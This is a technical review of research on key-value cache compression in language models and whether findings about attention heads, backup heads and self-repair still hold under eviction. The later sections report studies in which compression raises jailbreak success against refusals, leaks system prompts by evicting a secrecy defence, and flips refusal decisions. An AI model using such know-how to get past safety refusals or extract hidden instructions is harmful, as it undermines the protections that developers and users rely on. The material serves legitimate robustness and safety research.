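DuoAttention's training could also remove the cache from one of two heads that do the same job. Suppose heads A and B both copy a fact, and either is enough for the right answer. The penalty on the gates then favors keeping the cache for only one of them. If B keeps its cache and A loses it, the model answers as before, but the claim that head A copies the fact no longer holds. The training compares only the final internal vectors, which can stay nearly the same when only B does the copying.

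The experiments in RazorAttention, DuoAttention and CompressKV measure answer quality, memory, speed, and how much the output changes when heads or tokens are removed. None of the three repeats a published circuit analysis on a compressed cache. For the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small, that would mean rerunning the same ablations with the engine's eviction rule switched on. Benchmark scores can't replace this test, whether or not they drop.

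### Does the set of retrieval heads change from token to token?

A fixed list of retrieval heads works only if the same heads retrieve throughout an answer. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* by applying the criterion of Wu and colleagues (largest attention weight on the needle token being copied) to each generated token separately. They used a random identifier as the needle, so a model could not have memorised it.

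In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads retrieved at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some step. The set changed considerably from one step to the next. Lin and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of heads two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. It ranged from 0.28 to 0.51 between consecutive steps across five models, and from 0.18 to 0.46 between the heads active at a step and a fixed list of the 20 heads that retrieve most often overall. Lengthening the list to 100 heads lowered the similarity for Llama-3.1-8B from 0.35 to 0.12. Lin and colleagues conclude that longer lists still miss most of the active heads.

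The reported similarity of 0.12 is close to the maximum possible. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, the similarity can't exceed about 0.13 even if every active head is on the list, because the 87 idle heads also count in the denominator. An idle head on the list makes a compressor use more memory but does no other harm, so the important measure is the share of active heads that the list includes. A lower limit for this share can be calculated from the published figures. The two sets together contain at least as many heads as the list, so the number of shared heads is at least the similarity times the length of the list. The table applies this calculation to all five models, assuming that the published averages cover the same steps.

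| Model | Heads in the model | Active per step | Active at some step | Active heads on the top-20 list | Active heads on the top-100 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 13.0 | 238 | at least 54% | at least 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 9.7 | 149 | at least 65% | at least 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 20.2 | 415 | at least 46% | at least 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,600 | 6.2 | 172 | at least 67% | at least 99% |
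| Phi-4-mini | 768 | 6.1 | 176 | at least 60% | at least 99% |

A list of 20 heads can therefore miss up to half of the retrieving heads at an average step, while a list of 100 misses few. A hundred heads are about 10 percent of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, less than the 15 percent that RazorAttention protects. But the lists and the steps both come from copying tests, so this coverage may not hold for other tasks.

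Lin and colleagues also tested whether other heads can replace those active at a given step. At every step, they ran the model once to find the retrieving heads, discarded the token, and ran the step again with those heads masked. In Llama-3.1-8B, this nearly destroyed retrieval at most text lengths and needle positions. Masking the same average number of heads from the fixed list, or at random, did much less damage. In a second test, on 5,000-token texts, they masked progressively more of the active heads. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 by 20 masked heads, even though 4.5 to 7 heads from the fixed list had started to retrieve in place of the masked ones.

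The masking result is strong evidence that the model needs some of the heads attending to the right token, but it doesn't show that the heads missing from a fixed list are essential. At least 54 percent of the active heads are on the top-20 list, so the masked heads include listed ones. An average step has only 13 active heads, so masking up to 20 removes nearly all of them. A better test for compressors would mask only the active heads not on the list.

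The accuracy measure also magnifies small losses. An answer counts only if the whole identifier is right, and the masking is repeated for every token. A model that gets each token of a 25-token identifier right 95 percent of the time reproduces the whole identifier in only 28 percent of cases. A moderate weakening at each step can therefore reduce accuracy to zero.

Changes in which heads retrieve are a bigger problem for eviction than for fully protecting a long list of heads. A head that retrieves only once in a long answer still needs the target's entry at that step, and the engine can't recover an entry it has evicted. Lin and colleagues trained a small network to predict the active heads from the model's final internal vector, with F1 scores (which penalize both missed heads and false alarms) between 0.80 and 0.86. They propose using such predictions to fetch entries only for the heads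 about to need them. The engine would have to keep the entries somewhere, such as CPU memory, so this would replace eviction with slower storage.

### Why the detection method matters

Which heads count as retrieval heads also depends on the test used to find them. In the CompressKV experiments, Lin and colleagues masked the top 30 heads of Mistral-7B by the traditional retrieval score, and accuracy in a needle test fell by about 12 percent. Masking the top 30 by the semantic retrieval score lowered it by about 74 percent. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. This is probably because the traditional score gives a head full credit even if the answer token gets only slightly more attention than any other token. The semantic score adds up the head's attention weights on the answer, so it favours heads that attend strongly to it.

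A compressor that protected only the heads on the traditional list could evict tokens from more important heads. Masking can overstate the damage from eviction, though. Fu and colleagues compared the lists under eviction, with 128 tokens per head. On Llama-3-8B, budgets based on the traditional score averaged 30.38 on six question-answering tasks. Their new score raised this to 31.04 with the original test examples and to 32.00 with examples that require reasoning. On Mistral-7B, the three results were 31.01, 31.02 and 31.41. The choice of test mattered for Llama but hardly at all for Mistral, and even the worst list beat SnapKV by about four points.

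RazorAttention, HeadKV and CompressKV all use attention weights to score heads, so they would protect heads that make the attended name less likely, like the two in GPT-2 small, as readily as heads that copy it. Scoring each head by its contribution to the correct token's logit would separate these two types, but it would miss heads that act indirectly by passing information to a later head. DuoAttention's gates capture both direct and indirect effects, but only for the passkey task and only for a whole KV head at a time.

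Grouped-query attention limits how much of the cache an engine can save while protecting against all these gaps. If the 238 heads that retrieved at some step in Llama-3.1-8B were scattered at random, about 65 percent of the model's 256 KV heads would serve at least one of them. An engine that protected all of these KV heads could save at most about a third of the cache. Protecting fewer assumes that other heads can make up for those left out, which planted-fact experiments across KV heads can test. For a claim about a particular head, the first thing to check is whether the engine protects its KV head, and the second is which tokens are still in that KV head's cache when the head has to read them.

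## Do other heads make up for a token that one head has lost?

Many eviction rules choose which tokens to keep separately for each KV head, so a token that one KV head has lost may still be in another's cache. If the model can use that copy, its answers may stay correct even though a different head now supplies the information. Wang and colleagues tested this in *Random Attention*, their study of eviction during long chains of reasoning.

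### A fact kept in only some KV heads

Wang and colleagues inserted an invented fact, such as "Let zq = 4729", into reasoning that a model had written for MATH500 problems. At the end, 1,536 tokens after the fact, they added a question that required the number. Qwen3-4B processed this text with room for 1,024 older tokens per KV head. Between the fact and the question, the engine cut the cache back 15 times by deleting tokens at random. The random deletion did not apply to the fact, which they kept in KV heads they had selected and deleted from all others. They fed in the whole text token by token, so the model couldn't restate the fact before the question.

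Qwen3-4B has 36 layers with eight KV heads each, 288 in total, but the results refer to only eight heads. The paper doesn't define "head", but it most likely means one index across all layers, such as KV head 3 of every layer. Keeping the fact in "all eight" heads gave 99 percent success, close to the 98.6 percent that an appendix reports for a cache that keeps the fact everywhere. If "all eight" meant the heads of a single layer, the fact would have been missing from the other 35 layers.

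The table uses this reading. The last column is a calculation that assumes the model gets each of the four digits right independently.

| Where the fact survives | KV heads that hold it | Number reproduced | Implied success per digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 of 288 | 0% | – |
| Best single index | 36 | 3% | 42% |
| Best two together | 72 | 60% | 88% |
| Three | 108 | 83% | 95% |
| All eight | 288 | 99% | 99.7% |

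The second-best index alone gave 1 percent, so two groups of heads that were each nearly useless alone recovered the number in most trials when combined. The scoring exaggerates this jump because it counts one wrong digit as complete failure, but the implied success rate per digit still doubles.

KV head 3 in layer 10 has no particular connection to KV head 3 in layer 20, so each index covers an arbitrary eighth of the model's heads. The heads that can retrieve the number are probably spread over several indices, so the 3 percent is not the performance of a single retrieval head. The experiment does show that the model can often recover a fact that three quarters of its KV heads have lost, if the right quarter keeps it.

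In another variant, Wang and colleagues spread the fact's tokens across KV heads so that no head held two consecutive ones. The model reproduced the number in 33 percent of trials, compared with 39 percent when the same number of copies stayed in whole sentences. Different heads can therefore supply different parts of the number. They also placed two facts in different heads and asked a question that required both. Together, the surviving copies of the two facts closed 31 percent of the gap in log-probability between deleting the facts everywhere and keeping them everywhere. Separately, they closed 10 and 16 percent. On this graded scale, the combined gain is only slightly more than the sum of the separate gains.

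The first row of the table bears on whether neighbouring tokens preserve information from a deleted one. The tokens just after the fact could attend to it before the engine deleted it, and each had about a 40 percent chance of staying in any given KV head until the question, but the model never recovered the number. The surrounding text was unrelated to the fact, so attending to it would have done little to help the model process later tokens. Those tokens might preserve more if the text went on to use the number.

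### Why random eviction costs so little in reasoning

Wang and colleagues ran this probe to explain why a very simple eviction rule works. Their method, also called Random Attention, keeps the whole prompt and evicts older generated tokens at random, separately in each KV head. On MATH500, Qwen3-4B scored 93.9 with the full cache. With about a quarter of that cache, it scored 87.4 with random eviction, 70.3 with SnapKV, and 86.4 with TriAttention, which predicts how strongly future queries will attend to each key. Across four models and five sets of tasks, the difference between random eviction and TriAttention ranged from −2.8 to +2.9 points and averaged zero.

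Much of the gap between the other rules came from losing the prompt. SnapKV kept only 11 to 22 percent of the prompt in a given KV head. When Wang and colleagues protected the prompt, SnapKV's score rose from 70.3 to 82.9. Without that protection, random eviction scored 45.9. In 27 comparisons where the scored rules also kept the prompt, none beat random eviction.

*Protection Is (Nearly) All You Need* (Garcia, 2026) reports a similar result for long documents, where the prompt itself can exceed the cache budget. Seven eviction policies, including H2O, SnapKV and random eviction, scored close to zero on six models if they didn't protect the two ends of the prompt. With a 256-token cache, reserving 10 percent of it for each end recovered 69 to 90 percent of the quality of a 2,048-token reference cache on seven models. The choice of policy can still matter when the prompt is protected. On programming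 problems, TriAttention beat random eviction by 2.3 points on Qwen3-14B and 2.8 on Qwen3-32B, although both keep the prompt.

These results alone don't show that heads compensate for one another. Wang and colleagues tested this with a control in which every KV head kept the same random tokens, so a token lost in one head was lost in all. Qwen3-4B scored 87.1 on MATH500 in this control, against 87.4 when each head's tokens were chosen independently. With half the budget, the scores were 78.8 and 78.9. Having copies of a token in other heads made no measurable difference to accuracy.

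Wang and colleagues infer that the redundancy comes from the text, because a model that reasons at length keeps restating the values it is using. They didn't measure how often this happens. If they are right, a retrieval head may still copy the right value, but from a later restatement. The head would then appear to have stopped working in a test that checks only the original position.

Random eviction fails when the text states a fact only once. Wang and colleagues stated a passcode once and asked for it after 57 rounds of eviction. The model could never answer with random eviction. It succeeded in 0.4 percent of trials with SnapKV, 1.6 percent with TriAttention and 84 percent with R-KV. R-KV combines SnapKV's score with a penalty for keys that resemble others in the cache, which probably helps it keep a passcode that is unlike the surrounding text.

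Some heads probably still held tokens of the passcode, even under random eviction. If each KV head had the same room as in the planted-fact test, a token would have a $(1024/1088)^{57}$, or about 3 percent, chance of surviving 57 rounds in a given head. On average, nine of the 288 KV heads would still hold any given token of the passcode. But in the planted-fact test, even the best set of 36 gave only 3 percent success, so a few copies in the cache don't guarantee that the model can use them.

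### The Global Eviction Ratio and head consensus

Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, propose a measure of how often every head has lost a token. The Global Eviction Ratio (GER) is

$$\mathrm{GER} = \frac{\text{answer tokens that no head still holds}}{\text{all answer tokens in the context}} .$$

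Ananthanarayanan and colleagues tested five Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on seven synthetic tasks. The simplest asks for attributes of a single subject in a short passage, and another does the same with template-based biographies. The others involve repeated mentions of one entity, several linked entities, long passages, mismatched pronouns, and chains of facts that the model has to follow. They scored tokens by the attention they expected them to receive from future queries, and removed between 10 and 90 percent of the cache entries.

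The rate of hallucinated answers rose sharply near 90 percent removal and correlated strongly with GER. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues call this a "safety cliff", but it concerns made-up answers to factual questions, not whether a model refuses harmful requests. Quality began to fall before that point. F1 scores on the template biographies stayed above 90 only until about 40 percent removal, and with several linked entities, the performance of the 3B and 14B Qwen models declined roughly linearly.

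Ananthanarayanan and colleagues describe the sharp rise in GER as a phase transition, but ordinary probability can also produce a steep rise. The table shows how often all the KV heads in a layer would lose the same token if each head removed tokens independently.

| Share of tokens removed | Lost by all of 8 KV heads | Lost by both of 2 KV heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% | 25% |
| 70% | 6% | 49% |
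| 80% | 17% | 64% |
| 90% | 43% | 81% |

With eight heads, the loss more than doubles between 80 and 90 percent removal, although the curve is smooth. Qwen2.5-3B has only two KV heads per layer, so it has much less redundancy at moderate compression.

Real heads don't keep tokens independently of one another. In Wang and colleagues' logs of Qwen3-4B, each KV head under random eviction held 19 percent of the tokens that were 1,000 to 2,000 positions old, and 78 percent of those tokens survived in at least one head. Under TriAttention, each head held 13 percent, but only 20 percent survived in any head, because the heads kept nearly the same tokens. When an eviction rule ranks tokens similarly for every head, few of the tokens that one head loses remain in another.

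GER also counts a token as available if at least one head still holds it. It is unclear from the definition whether copies in different layers count separately. If they do, the passcode under random eviction would have a GER close to zero, although the model never reproduced it. A high GER is good evidence that tokens are lost, but a low GER doesn't show that the model can retrieve them.

Some hallucinations occurred when GER was low. To explain them, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues introduced head consensus, the number of different tokens that receive the heads' largest attention weights in a layer, divided by the number of heads. With 32 heads, it ranges from 1/32, or 0.03, when all heads attend most to the same token, to 1, when each attends most to a different token. Lower values mean more agreement, despite the name. Heads agreed more in early layers in Llama models and in late layers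 in Qwen models. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues suggest that heads that agree too much can't shift their attention to the surviving evidence.

That explanation needs a more direct test. The measure counts heads as agreeing when they all attend to the attention sink, so strong agreement could mean that many heads have nothing to fetch. Recomputing the measure without the sink would help separate these explanations.

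In Ananthanarayanan and colleagues' pronoun task, each passage describes a person, and some questions use the wrong pronoun, so the correct response to those is "I don't know". When the models saw the possible questions before the passage, Llama-3-8B's score fell from 75.6 to 60.9 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 78.9 to 52.0. The change in prompt order is the likelier cause of these drops. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues attribute them to eviction guided by the questions, but the scores come from their results at zero compression, where the engine had evicted nothing.

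### What compensates when researchers remove a head

Researchers knew that models compensate for missing parts before anyone tested eviction in this way. They call this self-repair. After an ablation, later parts of the model change their output and recover some of what the ablated part contributed. The first known case was the backup heads in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer could make another compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random parts during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

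Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair, which is how much the rest of a model compensates when a head is ablated, for individual heads on ordinary text. For example, if a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair, across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes it more than replaced the lost contribution.

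Not all of this repair comes from other heads. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of it to the normalization step before the output, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to make the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Other repair comes from parts of the model that normally lower the answer's logit. In copy suppression, a head attends to an earlier occurrence of a token that the model already favours and lowers that token's logit. In the Mary-and-John task, removing the heads that copy the name makes the model favour it less, so copy-suppression heads lower its logit less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to two such heads.

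Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether backup heads stay inactive until another head fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the eight backup heads that take over when researchers remove the three main name-copying heads of GPT-2 small. They ablated every other head twice, with the three main heads present and then without them, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. This ranking separated the eight known backups from other heads with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant head in tests that use only the intact model.

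Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts are active all along. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the signal. They then varied that signal in steps and measured the contribution $E$ of other parts to the correct answer. Most followed a straight line,

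$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda ,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the main neurons no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they signal the opposite answer. If a part has an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope $\gamma$ of −1.5, it lowers the correct answer's margin by 1 in the intact model and raises it by 0.5 at $\lambda = 0$. It looks like a backup that has switched on, but its response to the signal was the same throughout.

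The main neurons could influence 81 parts, of which 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three signal levels, and these predicted intermediate levels fairly well, with $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91. In the Mary-and-John task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the pattern, all with negative slopes. This is evidence against dormancy in those seven heads, but not against all dormant backups. The main experiments cover one task and one output token, mostly with individual neurons.

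If the account carries over to eviction, compensation should grow in proportion to the signal that eviction removes. After the engine evicts a sink, the same parts might counteract a head whose output has become too strong. Ahmad and colleagues didn't test signals stronger than those in the intact model, so this second prediction goes beyond their evidence.

Self-repair measured with a full cache may still overstate the protection against eviction. When researchers ablate the main name-copying heads, the backup heads can still read "Mary" in the cache. After eviction, a backup head can copy the name only if its own KV head has kept it. The copy-suppressing heads also read earlier tokens, so eviction can alter their behaviour too. Normalization and neurons don't read the cache, but they can only strengthen an answer that other parts have already written to the residual stream, or stop opposing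 it, so they can't recover a passcode that no head has read. None of these self-repair studies repeated its ablations with an eviction rule.

### Silencing a head and deleting its token

The planted-fact result seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who concluded that the retrieval heads active at each step are irreplaceable. Silencing those heads destroyed retrieval in Llama-3.1-8B. In the planted-fact test, however, Qwen3-4B still reproduced the number in 60 percent of trials after 216 of its 288 KV heads had lost the fact.

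Lin and colleagues silenced whichever heads were retrieving at each step, whereas Wang and colleagues kept the fact in the two indices that worked best. Both results are possible if a model needs only a few good retrieval heads. Silencing every active head leaves none of these working, but deleting the fact from three quarters of the KV heads may leave several of them with a copy.

The interventions also differ. A silenced head contributes nothing, but a head that has lost a token still reads the others. In the experiment by Lin and colleagues, the unsilenced heads could still read the needle. In the planted-fact test, a head could not read the fact if its KV head had lost it, however well suited that head was to take over.

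Neither difference fully explains why replacements failed in the first experiment. Several heads from the fixed list began to retrieve in place of the silenced ones, but perhaps they put too little attention on the needle, and the retrieval criterion doesn't detect that. The silenced heads may also have served other functions that the replacements couldn't. The comparison with randomly silenced heads doesn't rule this out, because random heads probably matter less in other ways. The experiments also use different models and tasks. One task requires a whole random identifier and the other a four-digit number.

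A direct comparison of silencing heads and deleting tokens would use the same model and prompts for both. At each step, the researcher would find the active heads, then either silence them or delete only the needed token from their KV heads' caches. If silencing did more damage, the heads' other contributions would matter. With grouped-query attention, deletion would also remove the token for inactive query heads that share the cache, so the comparison would also need a version that masks the token only for the active query heads.

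### Which claims redundancy protects

Redundancy often protects the model's answer, but not a claim about where a particular head attends. If that head's KV head has lost the token, a copy elsewhere can't restore the head's attention to it. A claim about what a head would write after reading a given token doesn't need redundancy, because that output depends on the head's weights and the token's value.

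Eviction makes claims that a behaviour needs a particular head less stable, because it can disable the backups that hid the head's importance. The planted-fact test shows this for groups of heads. The model succeeds in 60 percent of trials when two indices hold the fact, but in at most 3 percent when the fact is removed from either one. A researcher can't predict this change from an ablation on the full cache without knowing which other heads have kept the token.

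A set of heads can remain sufficient after eviction if it includes the backups and enough of them still hold the necessary tokens. Gong and colleagues found that adding the heads they had identified to an incomplete Mary-and-John circuit reduced their measure of its incompleteness from 0.47 to 0.24. A smaller circuit may explain the full-cache model just as well but fail when eviction disables one of its heads. A claim of sufficiency that could hold after eviction therefore has to include heads that seem unnecessary in the full-cache run.

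## Do findings about refusal and instruction following survive?

Reasoning models may cope with heavy eviction because they keep restating the values they use. A developer's instruction usually appears only once, at the start of a conversation, and the model has to obey it without repeating it. Models learn to refuse harmful requests in training, so the prompt doesn't have to ask for refusal, but the model still has to recognise from the prompt that a request is harmful.

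Three studies measure refusal and instruction following under compression and trace the damage to tokens, directions in key space, and layers and channels. None tests a head with a known function, so they can show which head-level claims are at risk but not which ones fail.

### Eviction bias

In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested the eviction rules StreamingLLM, H2O, SnapKV, TOVA and K-Norm on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. TOVA keeps the tokens that the last token attends to most, averaged over all heads in a layer. K-Norm keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors, because short keys tend to receive more attention. The prompts came from IFEval, a set of 541 with instructions that a program can check, such as answering in a particular language.

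Accuracy fell at different rates for different kinds of instruction. In prompts with several instructions, the models almost always answered in the requested language while compression was mild, but they quickly got worse at this as the engine evicted more tokens. The ranking of instruction types by accuracy also changed sooner in these prompts than in prompts with a single instruction. Chen and colleagues conclude that accuracy falls on some instructions because they are hard to follow, and on others because the eviction rule removes more of their tokens. They call the second cause eviction bias.

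To measure this bias, they wrote system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) with two parts, a defence forbidding the model to reveal its instructions and a directive giving it an IFEval task. They compressed only the system prompt, then sent a user message that either posed the task or asked for the instructions. They scored leakage by how much of the directive's wording reappeared, in order, in the answer.

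When the defence came first, the models kept following the directive even after the engine had evicted most of the prompt, but leakage rose sharply, especially under StreamingLLM and SnapKV. At the highest compression, leakage fell again because the models had lost the text they would have revealed, so a low leakage score there doesn't mean that the models are obeying the defence. When the directive came first, the models soon stopped following it.

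For StreamingLLM, the bias follows from the rule. Suppose an 80-token defence comes before a 120-token directive, and the cache holds 100 tokens. StreamingLLM keeps the first four tokens and the last 96, which leaves 5 percent of the defence and 80 percent of the directive. If the directive comes first, the cache keeps the whole defence and 17 percent of the directive.

The bias of the other rules is harder to explain, and Chen and colleagues offer only hypotheses. They suggest that SnapKV is biased because its observation window falls within the later instruction, and that H2O may favour recent text because tokens attend more to their neighbours. TOVA tends to keep the defence in either order, perhaps because commands attract attention. K-Norm treats the two parts most evenly, but the models still followed instructions badly, so the rule also has to keep the right tokens within each part.

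Chen and colleagues tried two corrections that leave the cache size unchanged. Whitelisting protects a hand-marked phrase, in this case the words that forbid disclosure and prescribe a fixed reply. Fair eviction divides the budget between the instructions in proportion to their length, then applies the eviction rule to each separately. In the example, fair StreamingLLM would keep 41 tokens of the defence and 59 of the directive, about half of each.

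The table shows the improvement in a combined score, averaged over runs that evicted 40 to 70 percent of the system prompt. The improvement is half the gain in directive accuracy plus half the drop in leakage. An improvement of 0.22 could therefore mean that leakage fell by 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, while accuracy stayed the same.

| Rule | Llama-3-8B, whitelist | Llama-3-8B, fair | Qwen2.5-14B, whitelist | Qwen2.5-14B, fair |
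|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | 0.196 | 0.220 | 0.169 | 0.183 |
| SnapKV | 0.051 | 0.047 | 0.124 | 0.048 |
| TOVA | 0.028 | 0.025 | 0.070 | 0.016 |
| H2O | 0.020 | 0.006 | 0.114 | 0.020 |
| K-Norm | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.082 | 0.014 |

Every entry is positive, but only StreamingLLM improves greatly on both models. The gain for fair H2O on Llama is smaller than its reported spread of 0.013. For SnapKV, H2O and TOVA, fair eviction also changes the scores, because only tokens from the same instruction count towards them, so their gains don't isolate the effect of equal shares. Both corrections require someone to mark where each instruction begins and ends.

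The effect also appeared in classification prompts of 1,000 to 2,000 words and was weaker at 2,000 to 3,000. Beyond 3,000 words, Llama or Qwen revealed the system prompt even with the full cache.

In this experiment, the engine cuts the cache before the user's message arrives, so the heads that fetch the developer's instructions can read only what remains of them, and even the first answer token is computed without full attention. Under TOVA, all heads in a layer also lose the same tokens, so a neighbouring head can't still hold a copy. Chen and colleagues report the share of tokens kept as an average over heads, so their data don't show how much of the defence any particular head can still read.

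### Refusals when later layers receive a quarter of the prompt

*AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) studied refusals under FastKV, which also changes how the model processes the prompt. All tokens pass through the layers up to a chosen one, here layer 15, but only the most recent tokens and those with the highest attention scores continue to later layers. Heads in those later layers can't attend to the other tokens, even during prompt processing.

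Llama-3.1-8B received harmful requests that another language model had reworded to get past refusals. With the full cache, 29.9 percent of the attempts succeeded on average over ten random seeds. With FastKV keeping 25 percent of the tokens, 63.2 percent succeeded. When Llama itself reworded the requests, the rate rose only from 44.0 to 50.6 percent.

By contrast, Ni and Lao cite a study by Jiang and colleagues (2024) in which SnapKV barely changed the success of such attacks. The timing of eviction may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues cite work by Qi and colleagues (2025) showing that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of an answer. SnapKV leaves the first token unchanged, but FastKV alters the computation that produces it. This explanation is an inference from how the methods work, and the two results come from different experiments.

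An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no standard refusal phrase. Irrelevant or confused answers therefore also counted, so the increase shows that the model refused less often but doesn't measure how often it gave harmful help.

Ni and Lao propose two explanations. Eviction may remove the words that mark a request as harmful, leaving later layers too little evidence to refuse. Or it may remove the specifics and leave only generic words, so the model falls back on stock safety text unrelated to the request. They didn't test the two separately.

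The signal for harmful requests comes from comparing the keys of harmful and harmless prompts at one layer. The harmful prompts came from AdvBench, a standard set of 520 such requests. The harmless ones were rewrites with the same sentence structure and a benign purpose. For each KV head, the keys are averaged over all tokens of a prompt, then over all prompts of each kind. The anchor is the harmful average minus the harmless one, following the method that Arditi and colleagues (2024) used to find a refusal direction in the residual stream. A token's harm score $h_t$ is the component of its key along the anchor, averaged over heads.

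At layer 15, a prompt's average harm score separated 104 harmful from 104 harmless test prompts with an AUROC of 0.996, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. On a separate validation set, the AUROC was 0.815 at layer 4, at least 0.98 from layers 12 to 22, and 0.945 at layer 30.

Such a high score shows that the keys distinguish the two sets of prompts, but not that refusal depends on this distinction. The sets differ in words such as "exploits" and "patches", so the anchor may detect vocabulary. A key affects a head only through its match with a query, and Ni and Lao didn't examine queries. "Harm direction" is therefore a safer name than "refusal direction". The anchor contains a separate vector for each of the model's eight KV heads, but the published AUROC uses their average, so it can't show whether one head or all eight carry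 the signal.

### What the harm penalty changes

AnchorKV uses the harm score to change which tokens FastKV keeps:

$$s_t = a_t - \lambda\,\bar a\,\max(h_t-\theta,\,0) .$$

Here $a_t$ is the token's usual attention score, $\bar a$ is the average of those scores, $\theta$ is a threshold between the harmful and harmless prompts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes harm-like tokens more likely to be evicted, rather than protecting the evidence that a request is harmful.

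The table gives the attack success rate and the average LongBench score for several strengths. With the full cache, the LongBench score was 49.23.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Attack success | LongBench |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain FastKV) | 0.68 | 47.64 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 47.55 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 47.48 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 46.57 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 44.81 |
| 300 | 0.78 | 43.68 |

At a penalty strength of 10, attack success drops by four fifths and the LongBench score falls by about one point. At 300, attacks succeed more often than without the penalty. Ni and Lao attribute this increase to the loss of tokens that carry the prompt's content. The attack results come from one model and one random seed.

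The improvement is hard to reconcile with their first explanation. If the model stops refusing because harmful words have been evicted, evicting more of them should make refusals rarer. The penalty may instead push the model towards stock refusals, which the keyword test would count as safe. LongBench results can't rule this out because the benchmark contains long-document tasks and has no harmless questions that sound dangerous.

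The published settings also can't produce the effect. To protect the main content, AnchorKV exempts the 30 percent of tokens with the highest attention scores from the penalty. Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens and FastKV always keeps the last 100. At 25 percent retention, it also keeps the 150 highest-scoring tokens among the other 900. The exemption covers the top 270 of those 900, including all 150 that FastKV keeps. The penalty can only lower the scores of tokens that FastKV would have dropped anyway, so the selection stays the same however strong the penalty is. Ni and Lao state 25 percent retention and a 30 percent exemption, but the experiment must have used a higher retention rate or a smaller exemption.

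### Refusals lost and gained under cache quantization

Xu and colleagues measured refusals with a quantized cache in eleven instruction-tuned models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters. They used 1,894 prompts, made up of 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, 320 from HarmBench, 450 prompts from XSTest, which mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them, 541 from IFEval and 63 of their own. The WildGuard classifier labelled each answer as a refusal or as compliance, and it agreed with human labels on 94 percent of 200 answers.

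Their main measure, the conditional flip rate, compares each model with itself:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits but answered with the quantized cache}}{\text{prompts refused at 16 bits}} .$$

Mistral-7B refused 328 of the 520 AdvBench requests with a 16-bit cache. With a 4-bit cache, it answered 50 of those 328, a flip rate of 15.2 percent. Its perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 5.22 to 5.37, so an operator monitoring perplexity would have seen little sign of this change.

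The flip rate leaves out requests that a model starts to refuse. At 4 bits, Mistral refused 322 requests, including 278 of the original 328, so it must have refused 44 that it had answered before. The table gives the same calculation for other models, using the published rates for AdvBench.

| Model and cache precision | Refused at 16 bits | Refused when quantized | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Perplexity |
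|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, 4 bits | 328 | 322 | 50 (15.2%) | 44 | 5.22 → 5.37 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, 4 bits | 378 | 378 | 40 (10.6%) | 40 | 3.70 → 4.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3 bits | 484 | 501 | 8 (1.7%) | 25 | 6.43 → 30.96 |
| DeepSeek-7B, 3 bits | 488 | 248 | 252 (51.6%) | 12 | 6.86 → 62.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 2 bits | 515 | 42 | 473 (91.8%) | 0 | 7.73 → 2,589 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4 bits | 515 | 52 | 465 (90.3%) | 2 | 6.52 → 44,985 |

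In Mistral and Mixtral, quantization changed many individual decisions about whether to refuse but hardly changed the number of refusals. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on a particular refusal, but weak evidence that the models became less safe overall. Refusals collapsed in DeepSeek, Gemma and Qwen, but perplexity also rose at least ninefold, so a routine quality check would have caught these failures. Llama refused slightly more even though its perplexity nearly quintupled, so perplexity doesn't reliably predict refusals in either direction.

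Qwen at 4 bits also stopped distinguishing safe requests from unsafe ones. On XSTest, the share of safe requests it refused rose from 4.8 to 97.2 percent, and it lost 60.4 percent of its refusals of unsafe requests. Its perplexity was nearly 45,000, so some of this may reflect incoherent answers that the classifier had to place in one category or the other.

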